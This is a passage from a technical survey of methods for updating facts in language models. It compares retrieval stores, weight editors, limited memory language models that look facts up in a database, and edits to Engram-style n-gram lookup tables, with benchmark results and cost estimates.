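The RAG system in WikiBigEdit puts two stored facts into every prompt, even if neither is relevant to the question. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, measured the harm that irrelevant facts can do. They compared MEMIT with a retriever that always adds the four closest edits to the prompt, for batches of 1 to 2,048 test records.

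Which method scored higher depended on the batch size. On MQuAKE, GPT-J answered 36.7% of the questions correctly with retrieval and 14.8% with MEMIT when the batch held one record. At 2,048 records, it answered 10.7% correctly with retrieval and 11.7% with MEMIT.

The ranking also depended on how success was measured. With 16 records from CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first of four methods when an edit counted as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. When GPT-J had to generate the answer, MEMIT scored 46.2%, behind retrieval (50.5%) and a method that put all 16 edits in the prompt (51.1%).

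MEMIT also did the least damage to performance on unrelated tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, unedited GPT-J scored 68.3%. After 2,048 records, it scored 66.8% with MEMIT, 66.0% with retrieval and 47.4% with LoRA, which Pohl and colleagues had tuned for much smaller batches. The models are old and small, and the experiment used single batches, which suit MEMIT, instead of a long sequence. Still, the retrieval result shows that a store can make a model worse at unrelated tasks without changing any weights.

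He and colleagues propose selective contextual reasoning to prevent this. The model checks whether a retrieved fact is relevant before using it.

A similarity threshold can't replace this check. He and colleagues found that questions that resembled an edited fact but had nothing to do with it often matched the store about as closely as questions about the edited facts. For example, one of the false facts in their tests makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, and a question about his mother looks very similar to that statement but is unrelated to it.

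They compared their method with ten editors, applied the edits one at a time and let the models write their own answers. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B after 839 false facts:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| WISE | 1.9 | 2.4 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| Selective contextual reasoning | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

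GRACE's edits were effectively tied to the exact wording of each prompt, so rephrasing the question brought back the old answer. Selective contextual reasoning was the only method to do well on the first three measures. Its lead was smaller after 1,301 edits from zsRE, when it scored 78.9% for efficacy and 66.6% for generalization, compared with 77.3% and 65.2% for AlphaEdit. The retrieval method was still far ahead on locality and portability. On the older Llama 2, it scored only 52.3% for efficacy with the 839 false facts, so a weaker model may fail to use a fact even when the store contains it.

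Tang and colleagues provide separate evidence that the relevance check matters. Their system, KEDAS, uses a small trained classifier to discard irrelevant records, and sends a question to the original model if no records remain. They tested it on recent Chinese economic statistics and company accounts, almost none of which the models already knew. With the classifier, Llama 3.1 gave its original answers to all the general-knowledge questions that accompanied the statistics. Without it, the model did so for 11.4% of them. The difference is so large partly because, without the classifier, every question went to a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to use retrieved edits.

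### Why adding a record isn't the same as updating

A relevance check can't help if the relevant record is out of date. Suppose Calder Foods adds the announcement of Peter Novak's appointment to its document store. An older record, which doesn't contain the words "chief executive", may still say that Ruth Amsel approves all contracts above a million dollars. A question about contract approval will probably retrieve that record, because it is closer to the question than the announcement is, and the assistant will still name Amsel.

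Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, designed ERASE to correct such records when a new document arrives. ERASE keeps its store as short factual statements, each with a dated history of when it was true or false. For every new document, it goes through these steps:

- It retrieves the stored statements most similar to the document.
- A language model labels each one as supported by the document, unaffected by it or now false.
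- The model tries to rewrite the false statements as true ones, using the document and the statements that still hold. If it can't, the old statement stays in the store with a date from which it is false.
- The model extracts new facts from the document and adds them.

For Calder Foods, the second step should mark the record about contracts as false, and the third might replace Amsel's name with Novak's. But a new chief executive doesn't always have all the powers of the last one, so the rewritten record could be wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could build up as a store grows.

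They tested ERASE on news articles and on invented conversations in which people change jobs, hobbies and so on. After all the articles, it beat ordinary RAG by 13 points with the model Mixtral-8x7B and by about 6 with Llama 3 8B. The conversations show more clearly what goes wrong when a system only adds records. These are Mixtral's scores when the speakers state every change directly:

| Method | Fact never changed | Changed once | Changed at least twice |
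|---|---|---|---|
| RAG with whole passages | 86.0 | 56.7 | 50.9 |
| RAG with separate facts | 82.7 | 51.5 | 52.7 |
| ERASE | 82.0 | 59.1 | 57.9 |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 88.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |

Ordinary RAG was 29 points less accurate on facts that had changed once than on facts that had never changed. Outdated records don't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by 17 points when Mixtral could read the whole conversation. ERASE recovered only a little of the loss and did slightly worse on facts that had never changed. With Llama 3, it beat ordinary RAG by 10 points on facts that had changed at least twice, but about 7 of those points came from splitting passages into separate facts, which doesn't require rewriting.

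ERASE didn't help with changes that the speakers left unstated, so ripple effects are a problem for stores as well as for weights. If Bob mentions a new job, for instance, a colleague at the old company is no longer Bob's coworker, even if nobody says so. On questions about facts that had changed once in these conversations, Mixtral scored 20.1% with ERASE and 20.9% with ordinary RAG. The first step often missed the affected records because it looks for text that resembles the new document, and a record can depend on a fact without resembling it. The models also made reasoning mistakes.

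Upkeep can improve even a more sophisticated retrieval system. In a later version of the paper, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) added ERASE to SelfRAG, in which a model decides when to search and assesses what it finds. This raised accuracy after the last news article from 36.8% to 47.9%.

### A cost model

The cost formula from the first section now needs separate terms for the upkeep of a store. For U updates and Q queries, the computing time is

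T(weights) = B_w + U · u_w

T(store) = B_s + U · (a + m) + Q · (r + c)

B_w and B_s are the set-up times, and u_w is the time per weight edit. For the store, a is the time to add a record, m the time to correct older ones, r the extra search time per query, and c the extra time to process the retrieved text. The two totals are equal when

Q* = [B_w − B_s + U · (u_w − a − m)] / (r + c)

Above Q* queries, weight edits take less computing time.

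Suppose an owner makes 1,000 updates and can choose between AlphaEdit and simple RAG:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| B_w | 38,880 seconds | the 10.8 hours of preparation reported by FisherEdit's designers |
| u_w | 16.1 seconds | He and colleagues, AlphaEdit on Llama 2 7B |
| r + c | 1.65 seconds | a typical answer time in the same test, doubled with RAG as Thede and colleagues found |
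| B_s, a and m | 0 | assumption: the search system already exists, and nobody corrects old records |

AlphaEdit then needs 38,880 + 16,100 = 54,980 seconds, or about 15 hours. Dividing by 1.65 gives a break-even point of roughly 33,300 queries. An assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day would reach it in about a month. The estimate is rough because it combines different experiments and assumes that doubling the time of a forward pass also doubles the time of a whole answer.

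Preparation accounts for most of AlphaEdit's total time. Without it, the break-even point would fall to about 9,800 queries, or ten for each update. FisherEdit, which takes 53 minutes for 1,000 edits, breaks even at about 1,900 queries. That is far fewer than in the first section, where the invented delay per query was much shorter. Selective contextual reasoning would also lower the break-even point, because the model has to check the retrieved facts before it answers. If the check added 1.65 seconds per query, AlphaEdit would break even at about 16,700 queries with preparation included.

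Keeping the store accurate also takes time. Li and colleagues report that ERASE uses about 1,700 tokens per query, plus 42,000 tokens for each of the twelve chunks in a conversation. But their totals for the whole dataset add up only if the 42,000 tokens cover an entire conversation. Upkeep would then use about 3,500 tokens per chunk, as many as two queries. If each of the 1,000 updates needed that much upkeep, the break-even point would fall only from 33,300 to about 29,200 queries. But if the 42,000 tokens are for one chunk, each update would use as many tokens as 25 queries, and AlphaEdit would take less time from the first query.

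Some stores also take longer to set up. Tang and colleagues spent about two hours training KEDAS on one graphics card. Editing took another 50 minutes because a language model writes each new fact in several forms before the system stores it. Limited memory language models need annotated training text before they can use a store.

Weight edits take less computing time for any service that gets many queries per update, but this calculation leaves out accuracy. For 1,000 questions about updated facts, AlphaEdit would save between half an hour and an hour of computing time compared with selective contextual reasoning, by the estimates above. On the 839 false facts, however, its efficacy was 34 points lower, which would mean about 340 more wrong answers. With the zsRE facts, it would be only about 16 more. An owner therefore needs to test the editor on the actual model and facts before relying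 on the time savings. The 16.1 seconds per edit, for example, come from Llama 2, where AlphaEdit's efficacy was zero.

Weight edits make most sense when there are at most a few thousand updates, users ask about those facts often and directly, and the editor has proved reliable on that particular model. They make even more sense if the model has to run without a store. But AlphaEdit takes 16.1 seconds per update, so the half a million updates from five months of Wikidata changes would take one graphics card 94 days, and nobody has shown that a model stays usable after nearly that many edits. At that scale, the realistic way to change the weights is LoRA with merging, which answers as fast as the original model but got 42% of the reworded questions wrong, compared with 16% for RAG.

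## Limited memory language models: training a model to look facts up

In the retrieval systems described so far, the model learned its own version of the facts before it was connected to a store. Limited memory language models (LMLMs) are meant to prevent this. Their developers train them from the start to look up names, dates and places in a database instead of memorizing them. If this works, the owner of the database can replace Ruth Amsel with Peter Novak in one record, and the weights will contain no older answer that conflicts with it.

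### Why a RAG model keeps its own copy

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every token of its text. If "The chief executive of Calder Foods is Ruth Amsel" appears often enough, the model gets better at predicting "Ruth" by storing the association in its weights. RAG leaves that association in the weights. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) point out in *KARLA* that the model may ignore a retrieved document, blend it with what it has memorized, or make claims that the document doesn't support.

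A team at Google met the same problem in an early attempt to give a language model an editable memory. Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, built a model that could consult 1.54 million facts from Wikidata. To choose an answer, it mixed two vectors:

q = λc + (1 − λ)f

Here c comes from the model's own reading of the question, f comes from the retrieved fact, and λ is the model's estimate of the probability that the memory holds nothing relevant. For a set of trivia questions, Verga and colleagues kept the supporting facts out of both the training text and the memory. The model answered 38.7% of the questions correctly, and 48.0% after they added the facts to the memory without retraining the model.

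Replacing facts was harder. Verga and colleagues swapped the answers to all the test questions for plausible false ones and changed the memory to match. The model gave the new answer only 30% of the time, compared with a score of 56.5% with the original facts. They attribute the drop to a conflict between the new facts and what training had stored in the weights.

### Training on text that contains lookups

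Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, started with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of passages, writing each as a triplet of entity, relation and value. Because GPT-4o processed each passage whole, some of its lookups relied on information that came later in the text, which a model writing from left to right would not have yet. The team therefore used a second model to find and discard the least predictable tenth of the lookups. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest and used it to annotate the whole corpus.

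This produced 54.6 million triplets, which became the database. The annotator also inserted a lookup into the text just before each fact. With the lookup in parentheses, the sentence about Calder Foods would become:

The chief executive of Calder Foods is (Calder Foods, chief executive → Ruth Amsel) Ruth Amsel.

The model trains on this text in the usual way, with one change to the loss, the quantity that training makes small:

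L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives it. The factor mₜ is 0 for the returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 everywhere else. The model is therefore not trained to predict "Ruth Amsel" inside the lookup, but it is trained to write "Calder Foods, chief executive", so it learns when to look up a fact and what query to write.

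The second "Ruth Amsel", after the lookup, still counts towards the loss, but by then the model has read the name and can copy it. Suppose an ordinary model gives "Ruth" a probability of 0.05 and a model that has read the lookup gives it 0.99. The loss on that token falls from −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01, so memorizing the name could barely reduce it further. But the lookup has this effect only for facts the annotator found. If the annotator missed a mention of Amsel's job in another article, the model trains on that sentence like any other.

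When the trained model answers a question, it writes the first part of the lookup, the query. A search program turns the query into a vector and finds the stored triplet whose vector is most similar, so a query about Napoleon's "birthday" can match a record for "birth date". If the cosine similarity is below 0.6, the program returns "unknown". Otherwise it inserts the stored value, and the model continues from there.

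If the owner changes the value in the Calder Foods record to Peter Novak, the next lookup returns the new name and the model copies it into its sentence. As with other stores, related records may need correcting too. The database has 8.5 million different relation names, so the same fact may well also appear under "CEO" or "led by".

### How accurate the models are

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs, with 124 to 382 million parameters, and four ordinary models of the same designs on the same text without lookups. On unseen Wikipedia text, the largest ordinary model had a perplexity of 7.7. The matching LMLM had 6.3 with live lookups, and 5.2 when every lookup returned the right value. These figures exclude the tokens in the lookups. When the team counted the query tokens but still supplied the right values, perplexity was 6.1. So it seems to be easier for a small model to learn to write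 a query for a fact than to memorize the fact.

They also ran three tests of factual accuracy. In FactScore, a model writes biographies and is scored on the percentage of its claims that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, it completes a sentence that is missing its last fact. In PopQA, it answers questions about obscure people, places and works.

| Model | Outside source | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
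|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382M | none | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382M | database | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 355M | none | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 355M, with RAG | Wikipedia passages | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| LMLM with the GPT-2 design, 355M | database | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

The 382M LMLM came close to Llama 2 7B on two tests and beat it easily on PopQA. Llama has 18 times as many parameters, but it had no database to consult. RAG clearly did best on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues explain that the T-REx sentences come word for word from Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia search nearly always finds them. RAG's weaker results on the other two tests may not apply to current systems, because the GPT-2 model had no training in following instructions or using documents. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large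 Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), says that RAG is better suited to long or unstructured material and to multi-hop reasoning.

The test conditions also helped the LMLMs. On T-REx the researchers forced a lookup where the missing fact belonged, and for the biographies they raised the probability of the tokens that start a lookup. They also rewrote each PopQA question as a sentence to complete. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the LMLM with better annotations and a different 360M design. It scored only 26.6 on PopQA, perhaps partly because they gave it questions rather than sentences to complete. In their newer model, forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so these models don't always start a lookup when they need one.

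Zhao and colleagues report that LMLMs understand language as well as ordinary models do. On five standard tests, the two 382M-parameter models, one of each kind, averaged 37.8 and 37.7. But random guessing would score 30.7, so models this small have little language ability that LMLM training could reduce.

The team also tested edits on a corrected version of MQuAKE. After the edits, the 382M LMLM answered 69.6% of the multi-hop questions correctly. GWalk, an earlier method with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 61.8%, and MeLLo scored 19.3%. This result is a best case for the LMLM, because its database held the benchmark's own correct triplets and the team had first trained the model on 5,334 other questions from the same benchmark.

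### Deleting a fact

An owner may also need to remove a fact, for example because someone has demanded the deletion of personal data. Researchers call this unlearning. TOFU, a standard test for it, consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget some, in this case ten. Ideally, it then behaves as if it had been trained only on the other 190.

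The test has two scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical comparison between the model and one that was never trained on the ten authors. A value above 0.05 means no clear difference was detected. Model utility measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

To make an LMLM forget, Zhao and colleagues deleted the ten authors' records. They compared this with methods that change the weights, including NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains a model to avoid the answers it should forget.

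| Method | Model utility | Forget quality (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the ten authors | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.58 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| LMLM method, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM, 382M | 0.43 | 0.70 |

NPO also made the model forget the authors, but it damaged the model's other answers. SimNPO preserved the model's utility but failed to make it forget. Deleting records made the model forget without lowering its utility. The 0.10 gap in utility between NPO and the 1B model is less certain than it looks, because two of the three measures behind the utility score depend on probabilities that Zhao and colleagues say they can't compare directly across methods.

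The main experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model that the team had fine-tuned to use lookups. It knew nothing about the invented authors beforehand, and the annotations were meant to cover every fact about them. The model soon learned to predict the facts during ordinary fine-tuning, but with the masked loss it remained bad at predicting them, as intended. The 382M model had learned to use lookups from the start, but its test used the same invented authors. Neither experiment tested what happens to a real fact that Wikipedia repeats in dozens of articles, some of them without a lookup.

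### What stays in the weights

Turning the database off gives some evidence about real facts. Zhao and colleagues did this with their LMLMs, as did Feldman and colleagues with Co-LMLM, which works similarly.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382M | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM, 382M, database on | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM, 382M, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary, 360M | 10.0 | 46.3 |
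| Co-LMLM, 360M, database on | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, database off | 18.7 | 27.4 |

Both teams emphasize the drop in scores when the database is turned off, which shows that the models were using it. A comparison with an ordinary model of the same size is a better test of what the weights hold. On T-REx with the database off, LMLM scored 13.5 points below the ordinary model and Co-LMLM scored 18.9 points below, so the training probably kept some facts out of the weights.

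But 38.5 is far from zero. Some of the correct answers must be guesses. One T-REx item reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and the expected word is "actor". A model trained on nothing about Sahni could guess this, and the answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first five words. Other correct answers are probably facts still stored in the weights. The score might even understate how many facts remain there, since an LMLM is trained to write a lookup at this point and has little training in continuing without one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

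The FactScore results are harder to use as evidence of how many facts a model has stored. FactScore measures the share of a model's claims that are true, so a model can score well by making safe, general claims. Without its database, the LMLM scored 12.8, only slightly below the ordinary model's 14.0, and Co-LMLM without its database scored higher than the ordinary model.

PopQA has the same problem. Co-LMLM scored 13.5 with its database off and the ordinary model scored 16.2, because even an ordinary model of this size memorizes few obscure facts. A larger model can memorize a fact from fewer mentions, so any sentences the annotator missed would matter more. When Feldman and colleagues trained Co-LMLM mostly on web text, 90 billion tokens of it, its T-REx score with the database off rose from 27.4 to 33.3. This may be a sign of such memorization, but it could also reflect better guessing.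 The owner of Calder Foods can expect an edited record to change the answer whenever the lookup works, but until somebody runs these tests on a large model, shouldn't promise Amsel that the name is gone from the weights.

### What lookups cost and where they fail

An LMLM takes little computation to update but a lot to build. Annotating the corpus took 1.5 times as much computation as training the ordinary 382M model. The lookups then made the training text longer, so training took 1.72 times as much. The total was 3.2 times the computation used for the ordinary model, though the annotations can be reused. The LMLM also answered more slowly, at 21.1 milliseconds per token compared with 9.5, because it has to write each query before it gets the value. Zhao and colleagues had not optimized this step.

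An owner could save some of the training cost by moving fewer facts to the database. The team tried this with a 176M model, starting with the facts that were hardest for an ordinary model to learn. FactScore was 10.1 with no facts in the database, 26.1 with half of them and 30.6 with all of them.

Lookups also go wrong. Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 lookups on T-REx and found exact matches in 64%. In 10% the database lacked the fact, and in 18% the unfinished sentence gave too little context for a good query. The rest had ambiguous names or several matching records. Restricting the 382M model to queries that exist in the database lowered its FactScore from 31.9 to 23.5.

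A wrong match can produce a sentence that looks as if it came from the database. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382M model looked up the year he joined a club. The search returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013" anyway. An advantage over an ordinary model is that anyone who reads the lookup can see that the year didn't come from the record, but a user who sees only the finished text can't.

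A triplet can hold a birth date or an employer, but not an argument or a chain of causes. Co-LMLM relaxes this limit by storing short pieces of free text. Instead of writing a query, the model searches with its internal vector at the point where it needs a fact. With 360 million parameters, Co-LMLM scored 21.2 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, compared with 5.6 for the rebuilt LMLM. But its records are harder to edit. A person can read the stored text "Ruth Amsel" and trace it to a source document, but can't read the vector that determines which questions retrieve it. Co-LMLM also makes a new entry each time a fact occurs in the corpus, so an editor replacing Amsel has to find every copy.

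To build KARLA, Crespin and colleagues fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models to query a database, which avoids training from scratch. They again left the returned values out of the loss. They report that the models follow the database even when it contradicts what the models had memorized. When a lookup fails, however, KARLA falls back on its weights, which already hold facts from ordinary training. Changing Amsel's record to Novak should therefore work, but if the record is deleted, the model could answer "Amsel" again. *Search From the Start* (2026) instead trains a model from the beginning to search for passages of text when it lacks knowledge.

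### KBEVO: training the store and the reasoning together

In an LMLM, the annotator decides what goes into the database before anyone knows which questions users will ask. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (Noonan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KBEVO, a method that instead shapes the database according to how well the model answers questions. KBEVO trains one model both to turn documents into triplets and to answer multi-hop questions by looking those triplets up.

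For each training question, the model writes four alternative databases from the same documents and then makes eight attempts at the question with each. Every attempt earns a reward r for how closely its answer matches the right one. The reward for database k is the average over its eight attempts:

r̄ₖ = (1/8) Σₘ rₖₘ

Training makes the model more likely to write databases that lead to good answers and to use them well. For example, a database receives a lower reward if it lacks a triplet needed to link WALL-E to the city of its creator's employer.

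Noonan and colleagues compared KBEVO with Search-R1, which trains a model to search ordinary text passages as it reasons. Both used Qwen3 models and the same 7,000 training questions, though KBEVO also had 6,000 worked examples from a Gemini model. Averaged over four question sets, KBEVO with 4 billion parameters scored 46.6% and Search-R1 scored 49.0%, so converting text into triplets lowered accuracy only slightly overall. KBEVO was ahead on two of the three multi-hop sets.

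They then tested edits on 1,000 questions from ConFiQA, a benchmark that replaces real facts with false ones. They changed the facts behind 100 of the questions in one test and 356 in another, and updated both systems' stores. KBEVO did substantially better than Search-R1 after the edits. But the comparison favored KBEVO, because its store held the benchmark's own triplets for each reasoning chain. Search-R1 had to find the same facts in full passages, and the software cut off each set of search results after 1,024 characters. This is good evidence that a model can reason with edited triplets when they are correct and easy to find. It is weaker evidence that triplets are better than text, and it doesn't test KBEVO's ability to build a correct store.

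That ability has a weakness, because the reward depends on the answers and not on whether each triplet is true. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reward training raised the share of triplets unsupported by the source documents from 1.5% to 6.2%, as judged by another language model. The share of reasoning chains that used at least one such triplet rose from 9% to 42%. Overall accuracy still improved, and removing the unsupported triplets improved it a little more, so the improvement didn't come from invented facts. But an owner who lets a model write the database still has to check the records against their sources, even though the records are readable.

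## Engram: editing a lookup table inside the model

Engram gives a language model a table in which to look up facts. Its entries are learned vectors, whereas a limited memory language model uses records that a person can read. DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram in January 2026 to make models more capable for the same amount of computation, not to make updates easier. But if the facts are in the table, an editor should be able to change one without changing the weights used for reasoning. EngramEdit, a method from October 2026, tests this idea.

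### How the lookup works

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens at each position in a text, such as "Foods" in "the chief executive of Calder Foods".

An ordinary tokenizer gives "Apple" and "apple" different numbers. Engram first merges such variants, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.

It then looks up the n-grams (short token sequences) that end at "Foods", such as the 2-gram "Calder Foods" and the 3-gram "of Calder Foods". A table with a row for every possible n-gram would be far too large, so a fixed formula called a hash converts each n-gram into a row number. Different n-grams can end up with the same row, so Engram keeps eight tables for each n-gram length, each with its own hash. Two n-grams that share a row in one table will almost never share a row in all eight. Engram joins the rows it finds into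 one long vector e.

These collisions may do little harm in normal use. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) gave the most frequent n-grams in a small model their own rows, and the model's predictions did not measurably improve. Collisions matter more when someone edits the table, because overwriting a shared row affects every n-gram that uses it.

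The vector e is the same wherever the phrase occurs, even where it doesn't fit. The model therefore compares it with the hidden state h, the running vector at that position, which already carries some information about the context:

α = σ( RMSNorm(h)ᵀ RMSNorm(W_K e) / √d )

W_K is a learned matrix, d is the number of entries in h, RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, α, is the gate. Leaving aside learned scaling factors, the quantity inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With d = 2,560, as in the main test model, a cosine of only 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, which lets most of the entry through, while a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07, which blocks most of it.

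A second learned matrix, W_V, turns e into the vector that the model adds to the hidden state:

h ← h + α W_V e

The original design also mixes in results from a few earlier positions before this addition. The rest of the layer then works as usual. The main test model does this lookup at only two of its 30 layers. Because the addresses depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the rows in advance with little loss of speed.

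Cheng and colleagues found that the gate opens at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". Their model computes eight gates per token, and they displayed the ones that best fitted this pattern. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic evidence from a larger model. In a question about the author of *The Pianoplayers*, one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 questions, rare n-grams tended to have larger gates than common ones. This is encouraging for an editor, because the names of obscure people and companies are rare n-grams.

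### What happens with the table switched off

To find out what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues suppressed only its output in a trained model. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on tests of reading comprehension, where the answer is in a supplied passage. The lowest figure was for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the highest was for C3, a Chinese reading test.

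They warn that the model always had its table during training, so switching it off may disrupt more than the recall of facts. They therefore concentrated on the two kinds of test with the clearest results. The good reading scores suggest that the model wasn't simply broken. But C3 is a multiple-choice test, so guessing would preserve part of its score, while it hardly helps on TriviaQA. The real difference between reading and recalling facts is probably somewhat smaller than the percentages suggest.

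Companies have since released much larger models with such tables. DeepSeek (2026) built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion parameters in its tables and 552 billion elsewhere. It looks up 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams at two of its 40 layers and leaves out the mixing of neighbouring positions. The tables have 768 million rows and take up 203 gigabytes, about 40% of the model's total size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar but smaller table.

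Chen and colleagues set every row in these two models to zero. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | DeepSeek, table on | DeepSeek, table off | Qwen, table on | Qwen, table off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

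DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 70% of its score on obscure subjects, so its table matters for them. But it kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, whereas the original test model had kept 29%. Size is one likely reason, since the original model had about 21 billion parameters outside the table and trained on 262 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion. A model that large can apparently store many well-known facts in its ordinary weights as well, so an edit to the table may have to override an old fact that the weights still encode.

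A model can also learn to do without its table. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two small models whose gates stayed almost closed, with values of at most 0.0141 after training. *Think Twice* suggests that earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens, so the table added little. The developer removed the table before release with almost no loss in performance. Anyone who plans to update a model through its table should first check that the model uses it.

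### EngramEdit, step by step

Cai and colleagues designed EngramEdit to update facts by changing only the vectors that belong to n-grams. It replaces Ruth Amsel with Peter Novak as follows.

First, the model itself writes four other versions of the prompt "The chief executive of Calder Foods is". It is instructed to vary the words just before the company's name, because the n-grams that end at "Foods" include them. For example, "Who runs Calder Foods?" uses the entry for "runs Calder Foods", not the one for "of Calder Foods".

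Second, the editor looks for a change to the table's output at "Foods" that would make the model answer "Peter Novak". Call this change δ. Gradient descent adjusts it, with all the model's parameters fixed, to make this quantity small:

(1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} −log P_δ(o∗ | x) + R(δ)

X is the set of five prompts, o∗ is the new answer, and P_δ is the model's output distribution when the editor adds δ. The penalty R(δ) discourages large changes and, as in ROME, changes in how the model continues "Calder Foods is a". All five prompts use the same δ.

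Third, the editor builds a matrix A with a row for each prompt and a column for each n-gram, putting a 1 where the prompt uses the n-gram and a 0 elsewhere. One matrix covers a whole batch of edits, so it also shows where different facts depend on the same entry.

Finally, the editor divides each δ among the n-grams. If uⱼ is the change to the vector of n-gram j, the matrix U holds these changes as its rows, and B holds the wanted change for each prompt, the task is to

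minimize ‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

and the solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the penalties λⱼ. The penalty is higher for short or common n-grams, since unrelated text is more likely to contain them. Like a ROME edit, this finds a target vector first and then solves for the least disruptive change that produces it, but ROME changes a matrix that processes every token, while EngramEdit changes vectors that the model uses only when their n-grams appear.

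A small example shows how the solution divides the change. Suppose there are only two prompts, "The chief executive of Calder Foods is" and "Who runs Calder Foods?" With the paper's default settings, and n-grams too rare to receive an extra penalty for frequency, the results are:

| N-gram | Used by | Penalty λ | Share of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Foods | both prompts | 0.41 | 15% |
| of Calder Foods; runs Calder Foods | one prompt each | 0.11 | 29% each |
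| executive of Calder Foods; who runs Calder Foods | one prompt each | 0.06 | 53% each |

Each prompt receives 97% of the intended change in total. A new wording that shares only "Calder Foods" with those prompts receives 15%, which may be too little to change the answer. A question about "the headquarters of Calder Foods" uses two of the edited entries and receives 44%, although its answer should stay the same. Only the penalty on how the model describes Calder Foods guards against this.

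EngramEdit saves each uⱼ separately under the exact n-gram and adds it when that n-gram appears, leaving the model's original table unchanged. This keeps edits from spreading through hash collisions and lets the owner switch them off.

### Results after 2,000 edits

Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. It has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. LongCat averages the table's vectors with the ordinary token vector before the first layer and has no gate, so its table is simpler than Engram's. Cai and colleagues derived a version of EngramEdit for gated tables but did not test it.

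LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The weight editors in the comparison changed these experts. These are the scores after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Method | What it changes | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | nothing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
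| Fine-tuning | experts | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit | experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning the subject's entries | n-gram vectors | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | n-gram vectors | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Both methods that changed only the subject's entries in the table kept specificity near its original level, while the weight editors lowered it by more than 20 points. Plain fine-tuning of those entries worked for only 59.1% of rewordings. Much of EngramEdit's advantage comes from its generated prompts. Without them, it scored 75.0 for generalization, and using the same prompts raised plain fine-tuning's score to 90.7. The joint solution adds a smaller improvement.

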